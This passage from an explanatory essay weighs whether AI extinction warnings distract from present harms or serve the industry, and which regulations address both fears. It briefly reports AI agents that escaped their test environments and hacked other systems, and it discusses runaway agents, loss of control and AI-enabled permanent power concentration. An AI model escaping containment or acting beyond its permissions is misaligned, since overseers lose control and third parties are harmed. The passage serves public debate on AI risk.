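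This is decent evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other dangers, but much weaker evidence about how legislators and funders respond. A survey participant can rate every danger as serious, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money to give. Legislators also hear from lobbyists for years, which is different from reading five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A better test would compare hearings, bills and grants from before and after the spring of 2023.

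### Whether extinction talk serves the industry

Horgan gave a harsher explanation for the warnings in *How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters* (2023). In May 2026 he summarized it by saying that the moguls resemble mobsters running a protection racket, because they promise to protect us from a threat that they create. He was adding this to an argument by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They regard stories of AI doom as clever hype, which suggests that AI must be extraordinarily powerful if it could kill everyone, and that the public had better trust the heroes who know how to manage it.

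It is hard to tell which moguls Horgan means, and this matters because the heads of technology companies have said very different things about extinction. He names neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement in his essays of October 2023, May 2026 and July 2026. The July essay mentions Hinton only for calling Ananthaswamy's book a "masterpiece."

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, but the heads of the richest technology companies were slow to voice such fears, which would be surprising if frightening people were good for technology companies in general. A month after the statement, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was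 "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Musk, who had warned of extinction for years, was an exception, as was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the statement.

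This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose interests in 2023 differed from Microsoft's. A young company may gain from persuading investors that its product could change the world, while an established one has more to lose from new regulation. Altman's statements also changed. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. A cynic would say that Altman warned people to get attention and later reassured them to avoid regulation, but he may have changed his mind.

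Employees are a better source on what people inside the companies believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which Solnit took as a sign of how deeply the public distrusts the industry. But publicly calling his former employers reckless would be an odd way to promote them, and safety researchers still working at both companies said they shared his fear, though they could all be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

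Two other writers offered explanations that month that do not depend on whether the executives are lying, since an executive could be truly frightened and still want rules that hurt competitors. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American companies would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that fear of superintelligence might help them achieve both. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how governments regulate it.

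Within days of the first publication of Stoller's essay, Amodei called for slowing the development of powerful AI models, according to an editor's note on a reprint. The call is weak evidence against the crudest version of the racket theory. A company that only wanted to advertise its product would have little reason to ask for less of it, but it would risk little by asking. A slowdown that bound every developer would also be a truce of the kind Doctorow describes. The call alone doesn't show whether Amodei wants one out of fear, commercial interest or both.

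The comparison with mobsters has another weakness, which is that a mobster can end the threat by leaving the shopkeeper alone, but if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on. Executives at any of these companies can use this as an excuse. The technology journalist Brian Merchant asked in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (Merchant, 2026) why the companies are still building AI if they believe there is even an outside chance of it killing everyone. Competition explains their behavior without justifying it, and it gives people who fear the companies a reason to want limits that apply to all of them.

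### Whether the two fears call for the same rules

Merchant's position is very close to Horgan's, though he reached it without referring to Horgan. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) tells readers that AI will not exterminate them and that they should worry about the people and corporations who profit from it. He says the companies have let their systems commit felony hacks, given the government machine-generated kill lists, and sold software intended to replace workers. In his view, AI did these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to. This explains the kill lists and the software fairly well, but it is less convincing for the agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

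Horgan doubts that anyone can ban AI, but Merchant thinks people can stop the "predatory" form of it and that most of them already want to. Merchant also suggests that the fear of extinction, although mistaken, may help fuel the movement against the companies. If he is right, the fear draws at least some people's attention toward the companies, contrary to the distraction argument. Someone who comes to a protest because they fear killer robots, for example, may stay because they object to data centers.

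Twelve days later, Merchant (2026) was gloomier, warning in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit." A frightened public might demand strict control of the companies, or it might put them in charge of its protection. The outcome depends largely on which rules governments choose.

In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that managing the existential risks will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Several of the pause letter's proposals would help address both. Independent auditors could look for dangerous behavior and unlawful surveillance. Making companies pay for the harm their systems cause would give them a reason to be careful, whether the harm came from a runaway agent or an executive's decision. Public tracking of large computing facilities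 would help a government enforce a limit on training and show citizens who controls the machines.

Other rules would reduce one danger but increase the other. A government might license only three or four companies to build the most powerful systems. That would leave fewer places where an accident could happen, but it would give those companies the kind of power Horgan fears. Alternatively, developers could publish their models for anyone to run. That would spread the power, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

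If engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, that would remove much of the fear of losing control. But it would also make AI an ideal tool for an employer who wants to replace the staff or a ruler who wants to watch every citizen, and no audit for runaway behavior would catch that problem. At the extreme, AI might let a small group hold power permanently. Swoboda and colleagues note that philosophers such as Toby Ord count a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential risk, so Horgan's fear of powerful people could itself be a fear of an existential risk.
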